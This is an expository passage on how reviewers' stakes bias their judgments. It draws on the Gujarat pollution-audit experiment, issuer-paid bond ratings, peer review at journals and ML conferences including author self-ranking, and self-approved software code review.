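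The rules already included some safeguards. Auditors needed recertification every two years and could lose their license for inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, a version of the compulsory rotation that reformers want for company audits. But the plant still picked the next auditor and could drop one who was too strict. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably skipping measurements.

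### The experiment

In 2009 and 2010, Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system. They studied the 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, that had to have this kind of audit. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left the other 240 in the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and the plants had to use them. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the readings. They visited unannounced and measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges were not allowed to audit this class of plant, so they were not competing for the work.

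In the second year, the fee also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. An auditor's score on the checked readings set the fee for all of their audits under the new system, so an auditor with ten such plants would earn 175,000 rupees more in the most accurate group than in the least accurate. A small sample of checks therefore gave auditors a stronger incentive than in the weld example, where the owner could fine the inspector only for the defects that a back-check found.

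### What the back-checks found

The back-checks gave the researchers an independent record of bad work, which most studies of review lack. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to plants in the old system, without warning the auditors or giving the results to the board. Under both systems, they could compare an auditor's reading with an independent one taken at the same plant at nearly the same time. The colleges visited both plants that had passed and plants that had failed, so the researchers could find plants wrongly passed and plants wrongly failed.

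Under the old system, auditors reported 7% of plants as above the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the back-checks found 59% above it. The auditors' readings also bunched just under the limit, with 73% of them between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of back-checks. Plants cleaning up just enough to comply would not explain this difference, because the back-checks would then have bunched as well.

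The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who measured honestly and hid only the violations would have had no reason to make a clean plant look worse. The pattern makes more sense if auditors often wrote down a safe number without measuring. In that case the main problem was lost discrimination rather than a threshold shift, because an invented reading contains no information about which plants are dirty. The board could not have corrected for this by treating every reading as, say, 30% too low. Inventing readings also differs from the sincere bias in the laboratory experiments, since people who invent readings know they are doing it.

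Plants knew when the auditor was coming but not when the back-check would take place, so they may have run their filters harder on audit days. This could account for some of the gap between the two sets of readings, but it would not explain why so many audit readings fell just below the limit, or how auditors could charge less than the measurements cost.

The table compares the two systems near the end of the second year. "Just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of it. All rows except the first follow from the researchers' regression estimates, so they are approximate.

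| Share of readings | Old system: auditors | Old system: back-checks | New system: auditors | New system: back-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particulates just below the limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |
| All pollutants just below the limit | 37% | 10% | 18% | 9% |
| All pollutants within the limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
| Water pollutants within the limit | 81% | 54% | 65% | 55% |
| Air pollutants within the limit | 90% | 59% | 70% | 73% |

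Under the old system, auditors reported 29 percentage points more readings within the limit than the back-checks did. The new system cut this excess to about 5 points, reducing false reports of compliance by roughly 80%. The excess disappeared for air pollutants, but about 11 points remained for water pollutants. These are net figures, in which any plants that auditors wrongly failed offset some of those they wrongly passed, so they don't give the two separate error rates needed to calculate d′.

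The new system's results can't be explained by it attracting more honest auditors, because the same firms reported differently under the two systems. Of the 34 audit firms active in the second year, 15 worked under both systems at once. Comparing each firm with itself across both years shows that a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to be within the limit at a plant in the new system. This is larger than the 15-point difference across all firms.

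### Whether the plants polluted less

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' own research network, reports this as a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

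The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly the dirtiest ones. This fits the way the board punished violations. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's electricity, compared with fewer than 10% when pollution was below 1.5 times the limit. A very dirty plant therefore risked much harsher punishment from a truthful report than a plant slightly over the limit did.

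A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the estimate. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall in pollution shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue against capping because those plants had long records of violations and other samples from them were also high.

More checking without a change in incentives appears to have done less. In a report to the study's funder, Duflo and colleagues (2013) describe a parallel test in which extra government inspectors raised the number of visits from about two a year to four. The board cited more of these plants for violations, but in preliminary results pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could have been due to chance. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that still separate an inspection from a penalty.

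They also tentatively estimated the audit reform's costs at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at about $7,300. The benefit estimate depends on uncertain assumptions about how much harm each unit of pollution does.

### Which part of the reform worked

The researchers introduced the changes together because they had too few plants to test each one separately. The experiment therefore can't show the effect of changing only who paid.

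Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. If the auditor's fee is fixed but plants still choose their auditors, lenient auditors will get more work. Random assignment prevents this, but a plant can still bribe the auditor it is given, and without back-checks nobody is likely to notice. With back-checks alone, auditors still hope that the plant will hire them again. In the decision model from the first section, random assignment and pooled payment reduce b, the reviewer's gain from approving, while back-checks and the accuracy bonus increase what the reviewer loses by missing a defect. The higher fee pays for the evidence the reviewer needs to make the decision.

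Auditors in the new system reported more pollution from the start, before there was any accuracy bonus, so the bonus cannot explain all of the difference. When the bonus began, their reported readings rose by a further 0.26 standard deviations relative to existing trends. The timing suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers also reassigned auditors that year and showed them how accurate their earlier readings had been, and either change could have contributed. The analysis uses only the auditors' reports, because the old system had no back-checks until late in the second year. The rise in reported pollution is therefore only indirect evidence that the reports became more accurate.

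Weaker evidence, which the researchers call tentative, suggests that back-checks can help even when the client pays the auditor. Late in the experiment, audit firms that had recently had a client back-checked reported more accurately at plants that still chose and paid their own auditors under the old system. The firms may have realized that checks were now possible at those plants too.

The higher fee probably did little by itself. The researchers estimated that taking real readings instead of inventing them cost an auditor an extra 26,000 rupees per audit, but the new fee was only 21,000 rupees above the old average price. Without checks, an auditor would still have earned more by inventing the readings.

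The old system was also very unreliable, so a similar reform of a better system might achieve less. Two years may be too short to see whether auditors start bribing the back-checkers. A pollution reading is also unusually easy to repeat, whereas rechecking the value of a patent takes another judgment. Duflo and colleagues add that assigning auditors for several years at a time may be better where they need time to learn a client's business, as in company accounts.

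### What Gujarat did next

The board's leadership approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012, but any change to the scheme needed the High Court's permission, which did not come until 2015. Harvard Gazette's *Pilot project prompts pollution control reforms in Indian State* reported that the new guidelines required random assignment and double-checking. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the plant nor the board can choose them, and plants pay a fixed price.

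*Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which funded the study, found that officials were still reviewing the audit reports themselves and not sending anyone to repeat the measurements. A former official told 3ie that the board had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions and left the rest for later. 3ie suggests that the cause may have been a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors.

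Gujarat therefore kept random assignment and fixed fees, which stop plants from choosing a lenient auditor, but left out the rechecks that would reveal whether auditors' reports are true. If plants now bribe their auditors instead, the reports alone may not show it. The experiment does not show how well random assignment and fixed fees work without rechecks, so its 80% figure is not an estimate of the statewide policy's effect.

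Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar reforms but had not changed their systems by 2019. India's national government issued the Environment Audit Rules in August 2025. According to Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal commentary, the rules provide for random selection of auditors, but if an auditor's report conflicts with a government officer's, the officer's prevails. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that auditor independence will also require pooled payment and strong penalties for misreporting.

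### When bond raters began charging the borrower

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. A higher grade lets the borrower pay less interest. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) used to earn their money from investors, who wanted accurate ratings to help them choose bonds. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and S&P did the same in July 1974. For about four years, both agencies rated the same bonds, but only Moody's had a financial reason to please the companies that issued them.

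Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this gap to study the effect of payment. Before S&P switched, it rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. After the switch, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. An economic boom or a safer group of borrowers should have affected both agencies' ratings, so the comparison with Moody's rules out many other explanations.

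Ratings rose modestly, by an average of about 20% of a rating category, according to Jiang and colleagues' (2011) summary of their work on bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. That is equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category and the rest staying the same. The rise cut the borrower's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, worth $51,000 a year in 1974.

S&P chose when to switch, so something else may have changed at the agency in 1974, such as its rating methods. But the ratings rose only for bonds with higher expected fees, where S&P had more to gain from pleasing the borrower, or lower credit quality, where the borrower had more to gain from a better rating. A general change in methods would probably have affected other bonds too.

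*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* suggests instead that borrowers who pay an agency may share more private information with it. This 2014 study found that after the agencies began charging issuers, they predicted defaults better and sooner, relative to agencies that investors paid. Their more optimistic ratings were also associated with higher future profits for the borrowers. On this view, S&P raised some ratings because it had learned good news that outsiders did not know.

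Private information could also explain part of the pattern Jiang and colleagues found, since it matters most for risky borrowers. Why it would raise ratings on average is less clear, because some of what an agency learns in private should be bad news. S&P may have rated bonds lower when it was uncertain about them, and stopped doing so once it knew more.

The two explanations could both be true, because an agency can get better at ranking bonds by risk and still rate all of them slightly too generously. Better default predictions therefore show that the agency became better at telling riskier bonds from safer ones, but they do not rule out that it also lowered its threshold for each rating. To test for that, researchers would need to know whether bonds with a given rating defaulted more often after the switch than bonds with the same rating did before it.

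Later evidence gives some support to the conflict-of-interest explanation. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Griffin and Tang on complex bundles of debt, which found that one agency's internal surveillance team made more accurate judgments than its business-oriented ratings team. The difference between the two teams' judgments also predicted later downgrades. According to a summary in the Review of Finance, a comparison across types of debt found that agencies gave the most optimistic ratings to the type that brought them the most revenue. Neither study assigned payments at random, but it is harder to explain the link between optimistic ratings and revenue by better information.

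Ratings would not necessarily become neutral if investors paid for them again. Some investors have to set aside more capital when they hold low-rated bonds, so they benefit when a bond with a high yield gets a good rating. The draft paper *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Gujarat's experiment avoided this problem because the researchers who controlled the central pool had no stake in whether a plant passed.

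## Scientific peer review by people with a stake in the paper

A scientist who wants to publish a paper sends it to a journal or, in computer science, more often to a conference. An editor asks a few researchers in the same field to review it, then decides whether to accept it. Reviewers usually work for free, so who pays them matters less than it did for auditors and bond raters. But they can still gain from acceptance. The paper may cite their work, and citations help researchers get jobs and promotions. The author may be a friend who suggested them as a reviewer. The editor may also be one of the paper's authors.

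The better studies compare reviewers of the same paper, some with a stake in it and some without, because a paper's quality cannot be remeasured the way the engineering colleges in Gujarat remeasured chimney gases. These comparisons can show that reviewers with a stake give higher scores, but not which reviewers were right.

### Reviewers whose work the paper cites

Authors have long advised each other to cite likely reviewers. *Cite-seeing and Reviewing* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this works at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2020 and the much smaller ACM Conference on Economics and Computation (EC) in 2021. Neither conference told reviewers who had written a paper, but reviewers could see whether it cited their own work.

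The researchers used only papers that had at least one cited and one uncited reviewer, and analyzed the difference between their scores. The paper's quality is the same for both reviewers, so it cancels out. Comparing scores across different papers would be misleading, because a paper that is off-topic for the conference is less likely to cite its reviewers and more likely to get low scores. Cited reviewers may also know the subject better or be more senior, so the researchers adjusted for self-rated expertise and seniority, as well as for how much each reviewer had wanted to review the paper. At ICML, they also measured how closely the paper's text resembled the reviewer's own publications.

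An uncited reviewer can also have a good reason to give a low score if the paper should have discussed the reviewer's earlier work. EC's reviewers flagged missing references in 110 of the 849 reviews eligible for the analysis. The researchers read these reviews, found three in which the complaint concerned the reviewer's own work and justified a lower score, and dropped those papers.

At EC, being cited raised a reviewer's score by an estimated 0.23 points on a five-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.06 to 0.40. At ICML, the same kind of model gave an increase of 0.16 points on a six-point scale. A stricter comparison that matched each cited reviewer with a similar uncited one gave 0.42 points, but it covered only 60 papers. One extra point from one reviewer moved a paper up the ranking by 11% on average. If the effect is proportional, 0.23 points would move it up by about 2.5%,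 which matters mainly for papers near the cut-off.

Reviewers may favor papers that cite them for reasons other than vanity. A paper that builds on a reviewer's work probably shares the reviewer's assumptions, and a reviewer who believes in a method may like papers that use it, whether or not they cite anyone. This preference would be closer to a shared error than to a gain from approval, and adjusting for expertise would not remove it. Stelmakh and colleagues acknowledge that some unmeasured trait of cited reviewers could account for their result.

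Excluding reviewers whom a paper cites would also exclude many of the people who know its subject best. For the study, EC's organizers adjusted their assignment software to give papers more of these reviewers, partly because earlier research had linked citation to better reviews. Making sure each paper also has an uncited reviewer would keep the expertise while limiting the bias.

Some reviewers also seem to make their approval conditional on being cited. *Are peer reviewers influenced by their work being cited?* (Barnett, 2025) analyzed more than 37,000 reviews from four journals that publish every version of an article along with its reviews. Reviewers cited in the first version were no more likely to approve it than uncited ones. In later versions, cited reviewers had an estimated 60% chance of approving, compared with 48% for uncited ones. Barnett also examined 441 cases in which the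 first version did not cite the reviewer and the reviewer's report mentioned their own articles. Among these reviewers, 92% of those cited in the second version approved it, compared with 76% of those who were still not cited.

Authors who added the citation may have followed the reviewer's other advice too, so their revised articles may have been better. But Barnett also compared reviewers who recommended their own articles with those who recommended other people's. Both groups were less likely to approve, but only those who recommended other people's work were more likely to reject the article outright. Barnett suggests that some reviewers who recommended their own work were leaving authors a chance to add the citation. A reviewer who does this is too strict with the first version and too lenient with a revision that adds the citation.

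The publisher F1000 has begun checking reviews that contain three or more references to the reviewer's own articles. Barnett also recommends flagging every such reference to the editor, who can judge whether it is justified.

### Reviewers the author suggests

Many journals ask authors to suggest reviewers because editors struggle to find enough. Acuna, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Author-suggested reviewers rate manuscripts much more favorably*, studied 7,965 neuroscience papers submitted to the journal PLOS ONE in 2011 and 2012, when it required suggestions but let editors ignore them. The journal accepted 89% of papers when the author had suggested all the reviewers, 79% when the author had suggested some of them, and 67% when the editor had chosen them all independently.

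These papers may have differed in quality. The researchers also scored the recommendations, with one point for each step from rejection through major and minor revision to acceptance. Across all papers, author-suggested reviewers were 0.36 points more favorable than editor-chosen ones. When both kinds reviewed the same paper, the gap was 0.22 points. Perhaps two-fifths of the overall gap therefore came from differences between papers, and the rest from differences between reviewers. Authors presumably suggest people who like their kind of work. Suggested reviewers also accepted invitations less often (46% versus 59%), so those who agreed may have been especially favorable to the work.

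A reviewer who recommends acceptance too easily can still write a careful review that finds real faults. PLOS ONE's editors could score each review from 0 to 100, and they scored author-suggested reviewers about 0.1 standard deviations lower than reviewers they had picked themselves. Even this small difference may be exaggerated, because the editors knew which reviewers they had picked. The suggested reviewers were clearly more lenient, but their reviews were about as useful to the editor. They seem to have set a lower bar for acceptance rather than been worse at telling good papers from bad, though nobody can be sure without knowing which papers deserved acceptance.

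An editor who knows that author-suggested reviewers are lenient can discount their recommendations. *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers* (2015) found some sign of this at two biomedical journals, where other reviewers' recommendations predicted the final decision better. Acceptance rates at PLOS ONE suggest that its editors did not discount the leniency enough, and the journal has since stopped asking authors to suggest reviewers.

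Making reviews public doesn't reliably help. Acuna and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same leniency where the whole process was public. At a third journal in the 2015 study, the *Journal of Inflammation*, reviewers were more favorable under open review, and the acceptance rate was 67%, compared with 50% when authors did not know who their reviewers were. The journal changed in other ways over the same period, but reviewers whose names authors can see have an extra reason to avoid giving offense.

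Some authors have suggested accomplices as reviewers, or even themselves under false accounts, according to The Conversation's *Here’s how competition makes peer review more unfair*. ICML's 2026 rules forbid any collusion between authors and reviewers, including unspoken arrangements, and violators may have their papers rejected. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *What’s New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, list collusion among the abuses that can lead to "cascading desk rejections", where a desk rejection is one made without full review. These penalties can deter deals but do little about a reviewer who sincerely overrates a friend's paper.

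### Editors who publish in their own journals

When editors submit papers to their own journals, they either judge their own work or leave the decision to colleagues who may depend on them. *A survey of biomedical journals to detect editorial bias and nepotistic behavior* (Scanff, Naudet and colleagues, 2021) looked for journals where this might be a problem. Some of the team had already noticed one, *New Microbes and New Infections*, where a single researcher had co-authored 32% of 728 papers. Its editor-in-chief and six associate editors worked for that researcher.

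For each of 5,468 journals, the team calculated the share of papers from 2015 to 2019 that came from its most prolific author. The median was 2.9%, but in the top 5% of journals the share was at least 10.6%. The team also measured how unequally each journal's papers were spread among its authors, then randomly sampled 100 journals that were extreme on at least one of these measures. They found the full editorial boards of 98. In 60 of these, a most prolific author sat on the board, and in 25 that person was the editor-in-chief.

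The researchers did not check the boards of ordinary journals in the same way, so it is hard to say how unusual 60 out of 98 is. Journals tend to recruit board members from their regular authors, and in a small specialty the same few people may do most of the research. Some of the prolific authors were journalists on a journal's staff, but the results were similar when editorials, letters and news were left out. In a correction, Scanff and colleagues (2022) reported that the most prolific author of research articles in a single journal had published 198 there and was a member of its board.

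Journals also accepted papers from their most prolific authors faster. About half of the journals reported when they received and accepted each paper, and in those journals the median wait was 85 days for the most prolific author and 107 days for everyone else. In 10% of them, the most prolific author's typical wait was under three weeks, while only 2% were that fast for other authors. The shorter waits could mean that the review was superficial or never took place, or that experienced authors' papers need fewer changes.

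*Reputation shortcoming in academic publishing* (2025) offers a better comparison because it looked at the same journals before and after they appointed a new editor. After the appointment, the editor's former co-authors and people at the editor's former institutions published more in the journal, relative to other authors. A small specialty or a productive author would not explain why the change followed the appointment. But the editor's acquaintances may have submitted more papers, and ruling that out would require records of the papers the journal rejected.

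### Reviewers who gain from rejection

Reviewers can also compete with the author for money, jobs or credit. *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016) studied this in a laboratory with 144 participants. In each round, participants drew an image on a computer, submitted it to one of several exhibitions, and scored three other people's images from 0 to 10. Images with high scores were displayed and earned their makers money. In one version of the game, each displayed image earned a fixed amount, while in the other, the makers of displayed images shared the reward, so each extra image on display left less for the rest.

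When participants had to share the reward, many gave lower scores to images competing for the same exhibition as their own. Reviewers also agreed with each other less. The researchers had 620 people rate the images online as an independent measure of quality. Competition led to more rejections, but the images on display were no better on average, because reviewers also rejected more of the good ones.

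In the decision model, a reviewer who loses by approving has a negative b and so demands stronger evidence of quality. The reviewers were strict mainly with their rivals. Whether an image comes from a rival has nothing to do with how good it is, so the scores became a worse guide to quality, and discrimination fell. If the reviewers had been equally strict with every image, fewer would have gone on display, but the average quality of those displayed should have risen.

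In science, a reviewer often gains little by getting a rival's paper rejected. ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023. If it had a fixed number of places, rejecting one paper would raise the other papers' average chance of acceptance by only about 0.015 percentage points. A reviewer who is racing the author to publish the same result has far more to gain.

Authors seem to know who will be hard on them. PLOS ONE let authors name reviewers they wanted to avoid, and editors occasionally used those reviewers anyway. In the few cases where such a reviewer and an editor-chosen one judged the same paper, the unwanted reviewer was 0.8 points less favorable, more than three times the gap between author-suggested and editor-chosen reviewers. Some may have been rivals, but others may just have had good objections.

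### Authors' predictions about their own papers

Authors have the largest stake in a paper, but they also know it best. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, surveyed people who had submitted papers to the 2021 NeurIPS conference, a large machine learning meeting. They asked authors to estimate the chance that each of their papers would be accepted, and told them that the conference had accepted about 21% of submissions in recent years. The median estimate was 70%, while the conference accepted 25.8% of submissions that year.

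Authors' predictions of up to 35% were fairly accurate on average. Higher predictions were unrelated to the outcome, so papers whose authors gave them a 90% chance did no better than those given 50%. More than 5% of the predictions were 100%.

Authors were promised that their answers would stay confidential and could not affect decisions, so they had little to gain by exaggerating. Some may have feared a leak, and the response rate was only about a quarter, but their optimism was probably mostly sincere. It also persisted after criticism. In a later survey with a lower response rate, authors reported that the reviews had improved their opinion of their paper in over 30% of responses about papers that NeurIPS went on to reject.

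The same authors were much better at comparing their own papers. The survey asked those with several submissions to rank them by scientific contribution. When NeurIPS accepted one of two papers and rejected the other, the author had ranked the accepted one higher 66% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Ranking the papers by the authors' predicted chances of acceptance gave very similar results, so the predictions were useful for telling which paper was better, even though they were far too high.

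This is possible because an author's optimism affects all of their papers. Suppose an author's opinion of a paper is its true quality, plus the author's optimism, plus some error specific to that paper. When the author compares two of their own papers, the optimism cancels out. It doesn't cancel when someone compares one author's 90% with another author's 50%, because the second author may just be more modest. An author can therefore have a badly shifted threshold and still discriminate between their own papers.

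An author can also have a favorite, such as the paper that took the most work, and that bias does not cancel out. Co-authors who ranked the same two papers disagreed 32% of the time. Reviewers are inconsistent too. NeurIPS sent a tenth of its 2021 submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of them. Since each committee accepts only about a quarter of papers, each rejected nearly half of the papers the other accepted.

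### Using the author's order and ignoring the author's level

The statistician Weijie Su proposed the *isotonic mechanism* to combine authors' rankings with reviewers' scores. An author with several submissions ranks them from best to worst. The mechanism then adjusts the reviewers' scores to fit that ranking, keeping the sum of the squared changes as small as possible.

Suppose an author ranks four papers A, B, C and D from best to worst, and reviewers give them average scores of 5, 4, 7 and 3. B scored lower than C, although the author ranked it higher, so the mechanism gives both their average, 5.5. A's 5 is now lower than B's 5.5, so A, B and C all get the average of their original scores, 5.33. D already has the lowest score and keeps its 3.

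| Paper | Reviewers' score | Score if the author ranks A, B, C, D | Score if the author ranks D, A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5.33 | 4.75 |
| B | 4 | 5.33 | 4.75 |
| C | 7 | 5.33 | 4.75 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 4.75 |

The four scores add up to 19 in every column because the mechanism can only move points from one of the author's papers to another. Authors aren't asked how good their papers are, so an author who thinks all four are brilliant can't raise their average score.

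Su has proved that, under certain conditions, authors do best by ranking their papers honestly. One condition is that each extra point is worth at least as much to the author as the one before, so that scores of 7 and 3 are worth at least as much as two scores of 5. This may not hold when authors care only about acceptance. If the conference accepts everything above 4.5, the honest ranking in the table gets three papers accepted and the false one gets all four. Authors don't know the reviewers' scores when they rank, but one who expects a good average could rank falsely in the hope of getting a weak paper accepted.

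*The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea with 1,342 authors, who ranked 2,592 submissions knowing that their answers would not affect decisions. Su co-wrote this study and a later one on citations, and so has a stake in how well the rankings perform. ICML accepted 38% of the papers that authors ranked first and 26% of those they ranked last. The survey also asked authors how likely their last-ranked paper was to score at least as high as their first-ranked one. Their average answer was 37%, and it happened 42% of the time. Authors were therefore only slightly overconfident about the order of their papers, whereas authors at NeurIPS had estimated their chance of acceptance at nearly three times the actual rate.

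To test the adjusted scores, the researchers picked one review of each paper at random, adjusted its score with the mechanism, and compared the result with the average of the paper's other reviews. The mean squared error fell about 21%, from 2.57 to 2.02. Some of this improvement may come from averaging alone. A single reviewer's score is so noisy that pulling an author's papers toward their common average can reduce the error even if the ranking is arbitrary. The researchers also treated the other reviewers' opinions as the truth, so the test can't show whether authors see merit that reviewers miss.

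Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, tested the rankings separately by tracking citations to 1,527 of the ranked submissions for 16 months. Papers that authors ranked first received about 20 citations on average, twice as many as those they ranked last. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had an author who ranked them first. Many of those 17 would be expected by chance, since an author with two papers has to rank one of them first.

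The researchers conclude that authors' rankings predict citations better than review scores do. Accepted papers that authors ranked first averaged 27.4 citations, and those they ranked last averaged 13.8. Sorting by review score instead gave averages of 25.6 and 17.6. The rankings' advantage here depends heavily on one paper with 979 citations, which its authors ranked first but which got a lower review score than their other submissions. If each average covers one paper from each of the 280 authors involved, leaving it out gives a gap of about 10 citations for the authors' rankings and about 11 for the review scores. The evidence is stronger for rejected papers, where the averages were 12.4 and 6.4 when sorted by authors' rankings and 10.0 and 9.2 when sorted by review score.

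Authors may also promote their favorite papers more, which would increase citations regardless of the papers' merits. The result held after the researchers adjusted for self-citations and how early each paper appeared online, but these adjustments would not account for talks or publicity.

Rastogi and colleagues object that the mechanism treats an author's ranking as correct, even though co-authors often disagree. An imperfect ranking can still improve noisy scores, and the several methods the ICML researchers tried for combining co-authors' rankings all reduced the error. The more serious problem is that authors may change their rankings once these affect decisions. Only 59% of those surveyed said they would probably give the same ranking in that case. A professor might, for example, put a student's paper first to help the student find a job. The mechanism also doesn't help people with only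 one submission, and fewer than a quarter of ICML's authors had more than one.

For these reasons, Su, Zhang and colleagues advised against using the adjusted scores for most acceptance decisions. They suggested using the rankings to decide which papers need an extra reviewer or which award candidates need a second look. *Rejoinder* (2026) responds to other statisticians' concerns about fairness and strategic ranking. ICML has since introduced a self-ranking policy for its 2026 conference. Su and Su, the conference's integrity chair and associate integrity chair, announced the policy in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* and base it on three pilot studies. In the 2023 pilot, authors knew that their rankings would not count, so the pilot could not show how they would rank papers when acceptance was at stake. Su, Zhang and colleagues recommend a randomized experiment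 in which only some authors' rankings affect decisions, which would test this directly.

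## Software code review by authors and close colleagues

Programmers usually propose a change to shared code as a *pull request*, which a colleague reads before anyone merges it into the main version. The reviewer is often on the author's team and may need the change finished by the same date, whereas scientists mostly review papers by people outside their own group.

### Who approves a change, and what they gain

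Gerrit, a popular review tool, is typical. *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) describes how it works. The code's author uploads a change and can invite reviewers. On some projects, software picks reviewers who know that part of the code, or people volunteer. Reviewers comment on the change, and the author replies or uploads a new version. Each reviewer can also score the change for or against. A second group of people, or an automated system, runs tests. Each project sets its own conditions for merging, such as one positive score from a reviewer and one from a tester. Once the change meets those conditions, Gerrit merges it.

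Google has its own review tool, and it also requires that either the author of a change or a reviewer be one of the designated owners of that part of the code. In *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*, a study of Google by its own staff, Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues report that code authors still choose their reviewers, sometimes from a list that the software recommends, and that most changes go to someone on the author's team.

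A teammate who approves a change gets a feature that the team has promised, and perhaps code that their own next task depends on. They also clear an item from their queue, and the author may later approve their changes in return. Objecting means writing comments and reading a second version. Authors sometimes add to the pressure. When Murphy-Hill and colleagues asked reviewers why they and the author had talked outside the review tool, in 31% of the 691 explanations the author had contacted the reviewer at the start to introduce the change, request a review, give context or ask for a quick answer. Another 5% involved reminders that a change was still waiting.

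In *self-approval*, the author is the only person who approves the change. McIntosh and colleagues regard such changes as essentially unreviewed, because an author who submits a change already believes it is ready. The author also gains more than a teammate would from approving the change, and nobody else has looked for mistakes the author can't see. If self-approved code has more bugs, the lack of a second reader could explain it even if authors judge their own work impartially.

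### Self-approved changes and later defects

McIntosh and colleagues studied four releases of three open-source projects: Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and VTK and ITK, which process images. They divided each release into components (directories of code) and counted the defects that developers fixed in the six months after it came out. The table, calculated from the study's counts, shows how many components had at least one such defect.

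| Release | Components with every change reviewed | Other components |
|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0.0 | 222 of 1,201 (18%) | 32 of 138 (23%) |
| Qt 5.1.0 | 131 of 1,175 (11%) | 56 of 162 (35%) |
| VTK 5.10.0 | 1 of 8 (13%) | 14 of 162 (9%) |
| ITK 4.3.0 | 20 of 125 (16%) | 4 of 93 (4%) |

Fully reviewed components had significantly fewer defects only in Qt 5.1.0. These raw comparisons can mislead because frequently changed code tends to get more reviews and have more bugs. The researchers therefore built regression models that could adjust for a component's size, complexity, earlier defects, amount of recent change and number of authors. In these models, components with more reviewed changes had fewer defects in Qt 5.0.0 and VTK, but the link was not significant in Qt 5.1.0 or ITK.

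They then looked only at fully reviewed components, leaving out VTK because it had just eight, and tested three signs of a weak review: self-approval, approval faster than 200 lines of code an hour, and a lack of comments from anyone but the author. Components with more undiscussed changes had more defects in all three remaining releases. Hasty approval was significantly linked to defects only in Qt 5.1.0, and self-approval only in Qt 5.0.0.

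Self-approval had a large estimated effect in Qt 5.0.0. The model predicted five extra defects in an otherwise typical component if authors alone had approved at least 84% of its changes. Five defects would put a component at about the 95th percentile for that release. The model also predicted a defect once self-approval reached 16%, but the unrounded figure could have been much lower, because the researchers rounded every positive prediction up to a whole number, so that even 0.1 defects would count as one.

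McIntosh later added reviewers' expertise to the analysis in *An empirical study of the impact of modern code review practices* and again found significant links between weak review and defects. But Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) reanalyzed the Qt data from that version in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* and found that self-approval had little effect. Leaving out all the review measures reduced the share of variation in defects that their model explained only from 62% to 61% in Qt 5.0 and from 66% to 64% in Qt 5.1. They repeated the analysis on Google's Chrome browser, where most review measures had no significant effect and the rest had inconsistent effects across releases. McIntosh discussed the results with them and agreed that review measures were unlikely to explain more than traditional ones such as a component's size.

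Krutauz and colleagues also mapped how the measures relate to each other. Components with more self-approved changes had more earlier defects, and components with more earlier defects had more later ones. Self-approval had no direct link to later defects. One possible explanation for this pattern is that defect-prone components need many quick fixes, which their authors approve themselves. In that case, self-approval would be associated with defects even if it didn't cause them.

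Other confounders could hide harm. Authors probably approve their own changes most readily when the changes are trivial, such as a spelling fix in a comment, which would make self-approval look safer than it is. Adjusting for earlier defects can also remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure. If careless approvals in January cause bugs that developers fix in March, before a release in May, the model treats those bugs as a trait of the component rather than a result of the approvals. The two studies therefore leave open whether self-approval is harmful.

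### What authors find in their own code

Authors can find many of their own mistakes if they look properly. The best records come from the Personal Software Process (PSP), in which developers log every defect they find and the time they spend on each stage of work. Watts Humphrey led its development at the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research center at Carnegie Mellon University that also teaches the method and so has a stake in the results.

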